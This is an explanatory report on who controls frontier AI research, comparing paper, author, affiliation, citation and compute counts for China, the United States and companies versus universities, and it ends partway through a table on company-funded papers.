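# Who controls frontier AI research: what authorship, affiliation and compute data show

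## What it means to control AI research, and how it is counted

Frontier AI research is the work of designing, training and studying the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, known as frontier models. Universities, government institutes and companies all do some of it. Some publish a great deal, some own the specialised chips the work needs, and a few train the models. To find out which of them controls the research, researchers have mostly counted papers, the employers that authors name on those papers, chips and released models.

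Who appears to control AI research depends on what is counted. In 2025 Peking University ranked first for authors at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, in the sample of more than 10,000 authors used for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* Companies made over 90% of that year's "notable" AI models, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. Both figures can be right, because the first counts people who write papers and the second counts models, but neither counts the people who make decisions.

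### The powers that make up control

Control over frontier research means the power to decide what research people do, to stop it, and to decide who may use or read the results. Different people or organizations may hold these powers.

A doctoral student at a Chinese university might spend a summer as an intern at an American AI company. The student proposes the project, so the choice of question is at least partly the student's. The company provides a salary, data and compute, which is the computing capacity used to research, train and run AI models. If the company rents its chips from a cloud provider, that provider supplies part of the compute. The student's manager can veto the project at any point, and the cloud provider could end it by cutting off the chips. Once there is a result, the company's executives may still withhold it by keeping the paper in-house, or by letting the public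 use the trained model through a paid service but not download it.

The usual data cover some of these powers better than others. Author lists are the closest record of who chose the question, but a poor one, since an employer or a funder may have chosen it first. Chip estimates help show who has the means to do the research. Lists of released models show who had the means and finished a project. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public datasets on AI models and chips, notes whether the public can download each model, use it only through a service, or not use it at all, which gives a partial record of withholding. The largest gap is vetoes, because a project that a manager cancels leaves no author list, no model and usually no announcement. Any count of output will therefore understate the power of the people who can cancel projects.

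### How research comes out, and who keeps the records

Machine-learning researchers commonly post a paper as a preprint on arXiv, a free public server, before referees have read it. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) point out in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* that preprints often appear months or years before formal publication, which makes them the quickest way to follow the field.

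The authors then usually submit the paper to a conference. In AI, the big annual conferences have the prestige that journals have in most sciences. The most prestigious are NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Outside reviewers read the submissions, and the organisers accept a minority of them.

Companies also publish technical reports on new models. The developer writes the report, chooses what to include and posts it without outside review. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed details such as parameter counts (parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets), dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Some models are released with only a blog post.

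OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, authors and institutions, is the broadest source for papers of every kind, and Stanford HAI takes its publication figures from it. OpenAlex receives each author's affiliation as free text. It matches that text to an entry in the Research Organization Registry, an open list of research organisations, and takes the institution's standard name and country from there. So a paper's "country" is where its authors' employers are, whatever the authors' nationality.

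Matching affiliation text to institutions involves guesswork. OpenAlex's *Data reference* warns that matches can be wrong, and gives the example of text that could mean either the University of Washington or Washington University. OpenAlex also keeps only the first 100 names on any paper. A technical report with 300 authors loses two thirds of them, and a partner institution can be missing from the record entirely if its researchers are all listed after the first 100.

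OpenReview, the website that conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR use to handle submissions and reviews, has narrower coverage but tidier data. Authors keep profiles there that list their present and past employers. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) used the site to collect the affiliations on every paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Analysts can also use the profiles to follow a researcher from a doctorate in one country to a job in another. Technical reports that are never submitted to a conference do not go through OpenReview.

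Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) counts models rather than papers. It now has more than 3,700 entries, with fields for the developer, its country, the authors and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. When a developer does not report training compute, Epoch AI's staff estimate it. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, they multiplied 1,720,320 chip-hours by the chip's speed and a utilisation rate of 40%, and got about 7.7 × 10²³ operations. A rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, gives a similar figure. With 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the result is 8.4 × 10²³, which is close enough for most purposes.

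Fewer than a third of the entries are notable models. Epoch AI gives a model that label if it meets any one of several tests:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest
- historical significance

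Staff can also add models that they judge equally important. The tests for cost and users favour organisations with money and customers, which tilts the list toward companies. That is reasonable for a list of influential models, but it matters when someone uses the list as evidence about who controls research.

Epoch AI has its own "frontier" tag as well, which depends on training compute alone and not on ability. The tag goes to models that were near the top of the compute ranking on the day they came out. (The project's overview puts the cut-off at the top ten and its guide to the data fields at the top five.)

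### One paper under every counting rule

Suppose the intern's project ends in a paper with three authors. The student comes first and names the Chinese university as affiliation. The other two are employees of the American company. Here is how much credit each country gets:

| Counting rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional counting, by author | 2/3 | 1/3 |
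| Fractional counting, by institution | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First-author counting | 0 | 1 |

Under full counting, every country on a paper gets one full credit, however many of its people worked on it. Stanford HAI counts publications this way. The credits add up to more than the number of papers, so the rule favors frequent collaborators. Analysts can apply it to institutions too. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes a ranking of ICLR papers in which each institution got a full count for every paper it appeared on. If analysts then add up the institutions' credits to get a country's total, the country can be credited more than once for the same paper. The United States would get two credits from this paper if the two employees worked for different American companies.

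Fractional counting gives each paper exactly one credit. The common method divides that credit among the authors, which gives the American side two thirds. The ICLR analyst also published a fractional ranking, but divided each paper's credit among its institutions. Under that method, the company and the university get half each, and the company gets no extra credit for its second author.

In machine learning, the first author is normally the person who did most of the work, while the senior researcher who set the direction often comes last. First-author counting therefore gives some indication of who did the work but very little of who directed it. Listing a US company's employee first would move all of a paper's credit to the United States.

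So the paper counts as Chinese, American or evenly shared, depending on the row of the table. No row records that the company paid for the work and could have kept it secret.

The same problem arises when classifying papers by sector, as company or university work. One common rule counts a paper as having industry involvement if any author is from industry. The intern's paper meets this rule, and so would a paper with one company author out of twenty. Maganur and Kejriwal use a similar rule. For example, they label a paper with two authors from Arizona State University and one from IBM "mixed".

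Epoch AI uses a stricter rule, labeling a model an industry–academia collaboration only when at least 30% of the authors come from each side. If the intern's paper introduced a model, the split would be 67% to 33%, so the model would count as an "industry leaning" collaboration. With one more employee on the paper, the student would be 25% of the author list and the label would change to plain "industry", although the student did as much as before. The any-author rule would classify both versions the same way. It is therefore better for finding every paper with any company involvement, while Epoch AI's rule is better for identifying who did most of the work. On a large corporate project, though, Epoch AI's threshold can hide a real academic contribution, since ten academics among forty authors would fall short of it.

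### Measuring concentration

Counting credits shows how much each holder has. To judge whether a few holders dominate, researchers need a summary of the whole distribution, and they commonly use two.

The top-five share is the percentage of a total that the five largest holders have together. Economists use a similar measure for the top four firms in an industry. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the five compare with one another.

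The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is more sensitive. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all holders:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%. Squaring and adding the shares gives 900 + 900 + 400 + 400, an HHI of 2,600. The index is close to zero when many small holders divide the total, and it reaches 10,000 when one holder has everything. In American merger cases, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, according to *Lecture 19*, Elizabethtown College's notes on industrial economics.

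Squaring the shares gives the biggest holders extra weight in the HHI. If twenty small holders have 1% each and five big ones have 16% each, the HHI is 1,300. If one of the five instead has 60% and the other four have 5% each, the HHI rises to 3,720, although the top-five share is still 80%.

Both measures depend on which organisations are counted as a single holder. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's work under Google, while Epoch AI records Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as separate organisations. Merging two holders with shares *a* and *b* raises the HHI by 2*ab*, so treating a 15% holder and a 10% holder as one company adds 300 points even though the companies themselves have not changed.

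Applying these measures to compute requires a common unit, because chips differ so much in speed. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

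The unit is based on chips' specified peak performance, and chips in use can fall well short of it. The chip numbers are Epoch AI's estimates from company earnings, analysts' work and press reports, and most of its 90% intervals extend to about 1.5 times above or below the central figure. A modest gap between two holders may therefore not reflect a real difference.

Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, so chip ownership and chip use are also separate measures. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) covers ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a companion dataset that estimates the compute each leading developer uses. In the intern's case, the cloud provider would appear in the ownership data and the AI company in the usage data.

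### Missing and double affiliations

All the paper counts rely on affiliations, and many are missing. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of the 2024 AI publications it took from OpenAlex. Some authors leave out their institution or write it in an unusual form, some groups sign collectively, and OpenAlex fails to process some documents correctly. Stanford HAI thinks a change in metadata coverage probably explains the recent jump in the share without a country.

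A gap of that size can be larger than the differences between countries. A country with 12% of all papers has about 20% of those whose country is known, and either figure could be reported. The 20% figure assumes that the papers with no known country resemble the rest, which nobody has shown. Stanford HAI makes the same assumption when it drops papers with unknown affiliations from its breakdown by sector. Its publication figures also cover only work in English, so they leave out research that Chinese institutes publish in Chinese.

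Preprints are harder still, because arXiv's records have no structured field for employers. Maganur and Kejriwal took affiliations from OpenAlex and the web versions of the papers, then had language models sort the institutions into academic and industrial. On 100 records checked by hand, the models were right 86% to 91% of the time. Even in the IBM example they chose as an illustration, the model listed "Computer Science Engineering", presumably a department, as a separate academic institution.

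Many leading researchers hold both a university post and a job at an AI company, and Praas and colleagues count both affiliations for such an author. The intern might well list the company beside the university too. The full count would stay the same. Under fractional counting, an analyst who split the intern's share equally between the two affiliations would give China one sixth of the paper and the United States five sixths, instead of the one third and two thirds in the table. First-author counting gave China the whole paper, but an analyst using it would now have to divide the paper between the two countries or choose one.

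## The view that a wide research community leads, as paper counts suggest

Of the powers that make up control, the open research community has its best claim to the first, deciding what research people do. Frontier developers hire staff whom universities trained, and those recruits bring knowledge of a public literature that thousands of other people wrote. A developer can choose which ideas to scale up and keep the results to itself, but most of the ideas it chooses among, and nearly all the people who carry them out, come from outside. On this view, anyone who wants to know where AI research is heading should watch who writes the papers, and more and more of those authors work in China.

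One example is the ResNet paper, which came from Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in Beijing. Kaiming He, who studied at Tsinghua University and took a doctorate in Hong Kong, published it there with several colleagues. It introduced a network design in which each block of layers passes its input straight on and learns only a correction to it. This made very deep networks trainable, and nearly every generative model now uses the idea. *Nature* ranks the paper as the most cited of this century, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a *Washington Post* article by Damien Ma of Carnegie China. Kaiming He now has a tenured post at MIT and another at Google DeepMind. Because Microsoft paid for the work, an analyst would credit the paper to China by the laboratory's address but to the United States by the company's headquarters.

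The staff lists of frontier developers also support this view. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the 356 people who wrote the seven foundational papers of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, and found that more than half had never held an affiliation outside China. The Economist looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, a list that includes marketing and design staff, and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. But a university cannot veto what its graduates build at OpenAI, so the view has to claim something weaker than full control, which is that those who train the people and publish the ideas determine what a developer can choose to do.

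### Who writes the papers

Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications for 2024, up from roughly 102,000 in 2013. Of the publications whose authors' sector it could identify, universities produced 68.1%, government institutions 12.4%, companies 11.5% and nonprofits 4.6%. Measured by paper counts, companies are a small part of the field.

Companies and government institutions have a larger share of publications in the places that matter most for frontier AI. Universities' share is only 51% to 55% in the United States, China and Europe, so the rest of the world must be raising the global average. Companies write about a quarter of American AI publications and 18% of Chinese ones, and government institutions write another quarter of China's. State institutes may have less freedom than university departments to choose their research questions, which complicates the view that the research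 community sets its own.

China leads with 17.8% of the 2024 publications. Europe has 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. These shares are all too low because nearly two fifths of the publications have no known country. Among papers with a known country, China's share is about 29% and America's about 12%. The American share fell by three percentage points in 2024, but the number of papers without a known country jumped that year, so some of the fall may only reflect a change in the records.

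Head counts vary even more than paper counts. Digital Science puts the number of active AI researchers at 51,000 in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. Zeki, which supplies Stanford HAI's data on people, counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States. The two companies clearly define researchers differently. Students make up 47% of Digital Science's Chinese total, compared with about 30% in the West, according to The Economist. Students may well choose their own research questions, but they have little power to stop anyone else's project.

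### Where the authors studied and where they work

A paper lists its authors' employers at the time but not where those people came from, so several groups have followed the careers of people who publish at NeurIPS. MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute, began this work. Its first analysis found that the number of authors who had done their undergraduate studies in China rose nearly tenfold over a decade, according to MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem*. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), MacroPolo sampled 675 authors from the 2019 conference and recorded where each had studied as an undergraduate, gone to graduate school and found work. It used the country of the first degree as a rough proxy for country of origin. MacroPolo repeated the study for 2022 and closed in 2025.

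Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, then took over the project, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published its new edition in September 2026. They counted 25,677 authors on 5,823 papers at the 2025 conference and traced 10,280 of these authors, about 40%, from first degree to current employer. The career histories come from OpenReview profiles, which researchers fill in themselves. AI coding tools helped process the histories and people checked the results, according to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*.

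| Share of NeurIPS authors in the sample | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Took their first degree in China and stayed to work, as a share of all with Chinese first degrees | 57% | 69% |

Peking University replaced Google as the institution with the most researchers. Tsinghua came second, and KAIST in South Korea climbed twelve places to third. ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped off the list of top institutions.

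The United States kept 89% of the researchers who took their first degree there, South Korea 77%, China 69% and Europe 60%. China's rate is lower than America's, but it applies to a far larger group, since only 13% of the authors took their first degree in the United States. Multiplying the shares shows that people who graduated in China and stayed make up about 39% of the whole sample, which is nearly all of the 41% who work in China. People who graduated in the United States and stayed make up about 12%, roughly a third of those who work there. The other two thirds took their first degree abroad.

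Ma and Yang could follow only people with full career histories on OpenReview, who may differ from the rest. If doctoral students in China fill in their profiles more diligently than staff at Google, the sample will contain too many of those students and too few Google staff. The 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample, so the difference in method could explain some of the change between the two years.

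The Economist provides a useful check by applying MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the 2025 conference.

| NeurIPS 2025 authors | Carnegie | The Economist |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 57% | 51% |
| First degree in the United States | 13% | 12% |
| Chinese graduates who stayed in China | 69% | 68% |
| Work in China | 41% | 37% |
| Work in the United States | 34% | 32% |

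The Economist's Chinese shares are mostly a few points lower, so the Carnegie sample probably leans a little towards China. The Economist's figures still give the same ranking and show the change over time, since they put the share of researchers who started out in China at only 29% in 2019.

A deeper problem with both studies is that they treat NeurIPS authors as the elite of the whole field. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, as The Economist points out, and much of America's leading talent works in laboratories that publish little. The magazine nevertheless extends the trend and suggests that by 2028 China's top researchers could outnumber America's by two to one. That forecast deserves less weight because America's share will fall if people at American companies stop sending papers to NeurIPS, even if nobody moves.

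### Gaining researchers while fewer arrive

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025, while China had a net loss of 1,729. Stanford HAI, using Zeki's data, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. The two reports seem to disagree about how attractive the United States is to researchers.

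They can both be true, mainly because the Carnegie figure does not appear to be a yearly flow. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that 34.2% of the sample, or about 3,520 people, work in the United States. About 13%, or 1,340, took their first degree there. The difference is about 2,180, very close to the published gain. The same calculation for China gives a loss of about 1,690. So the net gain seems to be the number of people who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there, regardless of when anyone moved.

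Zeki tracks moves as they happen. Its twelve-month average of the American net flow, arrivals minus departures, peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and had fallen to 26.0 in 2025. If the underlying numbers are monthly, as the fractions suggest, the United States gained nearly 3,900 people in 2022 and a little over 300 in 2025, when it already had more than 220,000 AI authors and inventors.

A country can rely on researchers who immigrated earlier for a long time if they stay, and in the United States most have. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 Chinese researchers at American organisations who had papers at NeurIPS 2019. Six years later, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had moved elsewhere, according to KrASIA's *chinese ai researchers in us torn between promise politics*.

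The two datasets also cover different people. Zeki tracks talent outside China, so its count of arrivals probably leaves out a scientist who moves from Beijing to Boston. In the Carnegie study, most of America's net gain comes from China. In principle, Chinese researchers could have kept coming at the old rate while Indians, Canadians and Germans stopped.

More Chinese graduates now stay at home, and the share of Chinese researchers with a foreign graduate degree who have returned rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, by The Economist's count. For every American-origin NeurIPS author in China, the United States had 46 of Chinese origin in 2022 and 30 in 2025. American policy has probably contributed to these changes. Visa rules for Chinese graduate students in science have tightened, and last year Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese,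 after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to institutions in China.

The evidence conflicts on how much American laboratories now depend on Chinese graduates. Ma and Yang found that the share of US-based authors with Chinese first degrees rose by four points between 2022 and 2025. The Economist's sample puts that share at about 35% in 2025, which would be a fall from the Paulson Institute's figure of 38% for 2022. Both figures are above a third, so an American claim to lead the research community depends heavily on people who trained in China. The supply of new graduates from China is also becoming less reliable.

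### NeurIPS 2025 under several rules

The talent studies count people. Other analysts have counted the papers from the same conference, and their results differ depending on what they give credit for.

*NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, on the conference statistics site Paper Copilot, lists totals of 12,046 for China and 9,058 for the United States. The conference had fewer than 6,000 papers, so these cannot be paper counts. They appear to be author credits, one for each name on each paper. If so, a paper with ten authors from one country would add ten to that country's total, and the site's most prolific author, who had 25 papers, would be counted 25 times.

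The Economist counted first authors by country and found 2,152 in China and 1,810 in the United States. It was the first year that China led both the United States and Europe.

Praas and colleagues at AI World collected affiliations from every accepted paper and counted each institution once per paper. Tsinghua ranked first, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences.

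| Source | What earns a credit | Papers covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper Copilot | Each author, apparently | 5,526, of which 5,275 accepted | China 12,046, US 9,058; Tsinghua, Peking, Google |
| The Economist | The lead author's country | 5,763 | China 2,152, US 1,810 |
| Praas and colleagues | Each institution, once per paper | All accepted papers | Tsinghua, Google, Peking |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Each traced author's workplace | 5,823 | China 41%, US 34%; Peking, Tsinghua, KAIST |

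China leads the United States in all three country counts. Its lead is 33% in author credits but only 19% in first authors. Longer author lists on Chinese papers would produce that pattern, but nobody has published a comparison of list lengths to test this.

The order of institutions changes much more with the counting rule. Google is second when each paper counts once per institution, third in Paper Copilot's credits and outside the top three in the Carnegie ranking. This may be partly because professors with a second job at Google add to its paper count, while a study that gives each person one workplace may assign them to their university. The finding that Peking University replaced Google is therefore weaker than the finding that more of the authors work in China than in the United States, which holds under every rule in the table.

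The sources also differ on the number of papers. The NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The conference had two other tracks, including a new one for position papers, which argue for a point of view and need not report new results. Carnegie's total of 5,823 and The Economist's country figures, which add up to 5,763, presumably include all three tracks. Paper Copilot's 5,526 records include 251 papers that NeurIPS rejected, so some of its credits may belong to work that never appeared at the conference. These discrepancies are too small to reverse the country ranking, but they make small differences between the sources meaningless.

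In *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) compared the conference's 2024 and 2025 papers and found that China's output was growing faster than any other region's. The 2026 conference opens on 6 December (NeurIPS, 2026), and no count of its papers by country or institution had been widely reported by the day before.

### ICLR 2026, where the winner changes

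At ICLR in April 2026, the choice of counting rule changed which country came first. Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist at Seattle Children's Hospital, compiled the viral ranking that the South China Morning Post reported. With one full credit for every institution on a paper, mainland China had about 44% of the credits that went to the top 50 institutions, and the United States about 32%. Tsinghua alone had 332 papers, about twice as many as Stanford, Carnegie Mellon or MIT. When Lopushanskyy instead divided one credit per paper among its institutions, the United States had 28.3% of the total and mainland China 28.1%.

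China's twelve-point lead in the full count disappears in the divided count, probably for two reasons. The 44% figure covers only the top 50 institutions, where China's very large universities are concentrated. Chinese papers also seem to list more institutions each, and the full count gives China a full credit for each one. The full count therefore partly reflects how China's universities collaborate, so the divided count better measures how much each country contributed.

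Hong Kong had 7.7% of the top-50 credits, and adding it to the mainland's share would take China past half. It might well put China back in front in the divided count too, where the gap is only 0.2 points. The headline result therefore also depends on whether Hong Kong is counted with the mainland, which is as much a political judgement as a statistical one.

The ICLR data can also be split by the organisers' own opinion of the papers. ICLR accepted 5,343 papers in 2026. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, it chose 223 of them, roughly the top 4%, for talks ("orals") and gave the other 5,120 posters.

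SuanNi's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026* reports 5,000 credits for Chinese institutions and 3,785 for American ones across papers of all kinds. American institutions led in oral papers, however, with 222 (40.5%) to 158 (28.8%) for Chinese institutions, 85 for European ones and 84 for all others, according to BestHub's *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers*.

Those figures must be institution credits rather than separate papers, because the four numbers add up to 549, or about two and a half for each of the 223 orals, and one of them alone is 222. Full counting seems to favour China at this conference, so dividing the credit for each paper might well show a larger American lead among orals. About 6% of the American credits and about 3% of the Chinese ones came from orals.

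Tsinghua still had the most orals of any institution, with 19. Two companies had the most among American institutions, Microsoft with 15 and Meta with 14, followed by MIT with 13. Microsoft also does AI research in Beijing, so some of its talks counted as American may describe work done in China.

### Minor papers and major ones

One objection to these totals is that they count a result that changes how everyone trains models the same as one that nobody uses. ResNet, for example, counts as one paper. If promotion in Chinese universities depends on getting into NeurIPS, researchers there have good reason to write many competent papers, and China could lead the count without producing many of the important ideas. Anyone who concluded from the count that the community's centre had moved to China would then be mistaking activity for leadership.

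Citations are the usual reply. Stanford HAI identified the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year from 2021 to 2024 and credited each to every country among its authors:

| Papers in the year's top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

The American lead shrank from 31 papers to five. Most of the change came from America's steady decline, since China's count barely moved until 2024. China's jump of seven may not mean much, because Australia's count rose from two to fourteen in a single year. The 2024 list will also change as citations accumulate.

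Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the 2024 papers. Some of those also have mainland authors, so the two cannot simply be added. A combined figure would lie somewhere between 41 and 56, and anything above 46 would put China first. (Company papers have become rarer in the top 100 while companies' share of notable models has grown, which is a problem for anyone who reads the list as a guide to the frontier.)

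In 2024, Chinese publications received 20.6% of all AI citations, European publications 19.5% and American publications 12.6%. Relative to their shares of publications, American and European work was cited about one and a half times as heavily as Chinese work. Some of that gap may come from older papers that are still cited and date from when the United States published a larger share.

The objection is partly right. American institutions produce a larger share of the most-cited papers, and of the papers reviewers select for talks, than the raw totals suggest. The best evidence is the ICLR orals, which are recent. But even on these measures, American institutions are no longer far ahead. China has 29% of the oral credits and two fifths of the most-cited papers, and its share of the most-cited papers has grown.

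Citations and oral presentations are also imperfect measures, because citations take years to settle and a committee picks the oral presentations before anyone has had time to build on the work. Prizes are too few to be a reliable measure, but the ones at NeurIPS 2025 fit the same pattern. Researchers from Princeton and the University of Washington led two of the three best papers. The third came from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba.

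## The view that large companies steer research beyond their own papers

Companies wrote about a ninth of the 2024 AI publications whose authors' sector Stanford HAI could identify. Some researchers think this share badly understates companies' power, because companies also influence other people's papers by supplying co-authors, grants, jobs and tools.

Suppose a professor writes a paper with two doctoral students. A company's research award pays one student's stipend, and the other student hopes for a job at the company after a summer internship there. Their experiments start from a language model that the company trained and released. All three give the university as their affiliation, so analysts credit the whole paper to academia. But everyone on the paper has a reason to pick a question that interests the company, and the model makes some questions much easier to study than others,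 even though the company did not choose the question and cannot stop the paper.

This worry grew along with the companies' presence. In 2000, 22% of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one company co-author, and by 2020 the figure was 38%. Of the people who finished AI doctorates at North American universities, 21% went to industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Two papers then tried to measure the effects. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, estimated how far deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had changed who publishes. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, asked whether companies study a smaller range of topics. By 2021 critics were likening technology companies' support for academics to the methods of the tobacco industry and the US military, as Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues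 (2023) recall in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*

### What changed in 2012

In 2012 a neural network trained on graphics chips won ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognising what photographs show. Even the organisers had not expected it. Ahmed and Wahed treat this surprise as a natural experiment, since companies' earlier publishing plans cannot explain what happened after it.

They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences and 47 covered other subjects, such as mobile computing and algorithms. They then had to estimate how many papers companies would have published at each AI conference without the 2012 result. Subtracting the change at the other conferences would work only if the two kinds had moved in parallel before 2012, and the data did not confirm that. So they used a technique called the generalised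 synthetic control method, which models the missing number for conference *i* in year *t* as

Y = αᵢ + ηₜ + βxᵢₜ + λᵢfₜ

Here αᵢ is the conference's own baseline, ηₜ is whatever changed at every conference that year, and xᵢₜ is the number of papers the conference published. The last term covers hidden trends, fₜ, which affect each conference with a different strength, λᵢ. The model estimates the trends from the 47 other conferences, and λᵢ for each AI conference from that conference's record before 2012. The effect of deep learning is the actual number of papers minus the predicted number, averaged over the AI conferences and the years from 2012.

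| Extra papers a year per AI conference | Full counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | +46.6 | +26.0 |
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

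Nearly all the growth came from technology companies and elite universities, often together. Companies added about 8 papers a year per conference on their own and 41 with universities. Companies added six times as many papers with the top 50 universities as with those ranked 301 to 500. In the fractional column, the companies' gain is half as large because they shared so many of the papers. Universities ranked 51 to 100 have a loss there instead of a small gain, which suggests that their researchers still appeared on papers but made up less of each team.

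Two checks support the estimate. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they treated software engineering conferences as if they had received the 2012 shock, or when they moved the shock to 2009. So something about AI after 2012 drew companies in, but the method cannot identify what. Ahmed and Wahed mainly credit computing power, but AI also became far more profitable, which would have brought companies to the conferences whatever chips cost. The estimate also measures only companies' presence at the conferences, not who chose the topics.

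### Grants, internships and second jobs

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) looked for less visible ties to large companies in research on language processing, the field closest to today's chatbots. They first searched 78,187 papers for authors who worked at one of the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange's list. The share of papers with such an author rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. The list omits private companies such as OpenAI, so the true share was higher.

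They then looked up the CVs of 681 people who had published at the field's main conference in 2022. Among faculty with information online, 66% had received money from companies. The figure was 72% in the United States, 69% in China and 38% in Europe. Among students, 74% had held a company scholarship or internship. Google's parent, Alphabet, gave 18% of the grants they could trace, more than any other company.

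These percentages may be too high, because researchers who have won a Google award are more likely to post a CV, and because one small award counts the same as years of support. But even if the true faculty figure were half as large, company money would still reach many papers with no company author. The same seems to be true of social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) distinguishes ties that appear in an author's affiliation or disclosure statement from ties found only through a wider search, and reports that sustained funding and collaboration go mostly to a small number of academics.

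A second job at a company ties a professor to it more closely than a grant does. A professor who spends part of the week at Google or Meta can bring the company's questions back to the university and have students work on them. Ahmed and Wahed give the example of Yann LeCun, who worked for both New York University and Facebook at the time. If he wrote a paper with one Google employee, their fractional count would split his half of the credit equally between his two employers, so technology companies would get three quarters of the credit and the university one quarter.

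Other counts miss such people almost entirely. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, found only 18 papers, out of tens of thousands, with an author affiliated with both a university and a company. That figure is almost certainly an artefact of their data source, Microsoft Academic Graph, a catalogue that Microsoft has since closed. Ahmed and Wahed had avoided it because it does not keep an author's multiple affiliations.

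### Dependence on company tools

Most language researchers now adapt a pre-trained model, one that somebody else has trained on a large body of text, instead of training their own from scratch. Aitken and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading language-processing conference, and found that 87 used at least one pre-trained model. Companies had made nearly all of these models.

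For each paper, Aitken and colleagues also recorded the models, datasets and previous best results that mattered most to it. If a model was built on an older one, they traced it back to a model trained from scratch. Among the cited works published in 2022, most in every category had a company author, compared with 13.3% of that year's papers in the field's main archive. They conclude that researchers cite company work at least three times as often as one would expect.

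The 13.3% benchmark is too low because it comes from Abdalla and colleagues' method, which covers only the 100 largest technology companies and includes minor workshops as well as leading conferences. Aitken and colleagues counted any for-profit employer and found a company author on 44 of the 100 papers they studied, so a majority is only modestly higher than the share found by their method.

The 87 papers are better evidence. Researchers who have to start from a company's model can study only what the company has released, and the company decides whether to release the next one. Aitken and colleagues call this reliance, but add that it does not prove that companies have captured the field. A company may release a free model without intending to steer research.

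### Papers that companies pay for

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, followed the money instead of the employers. They took the funders that authors thank in their acknowledgements at ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. For 2018 to 2022 they compared 49,811 papers:

| Funder named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index |
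|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public body or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

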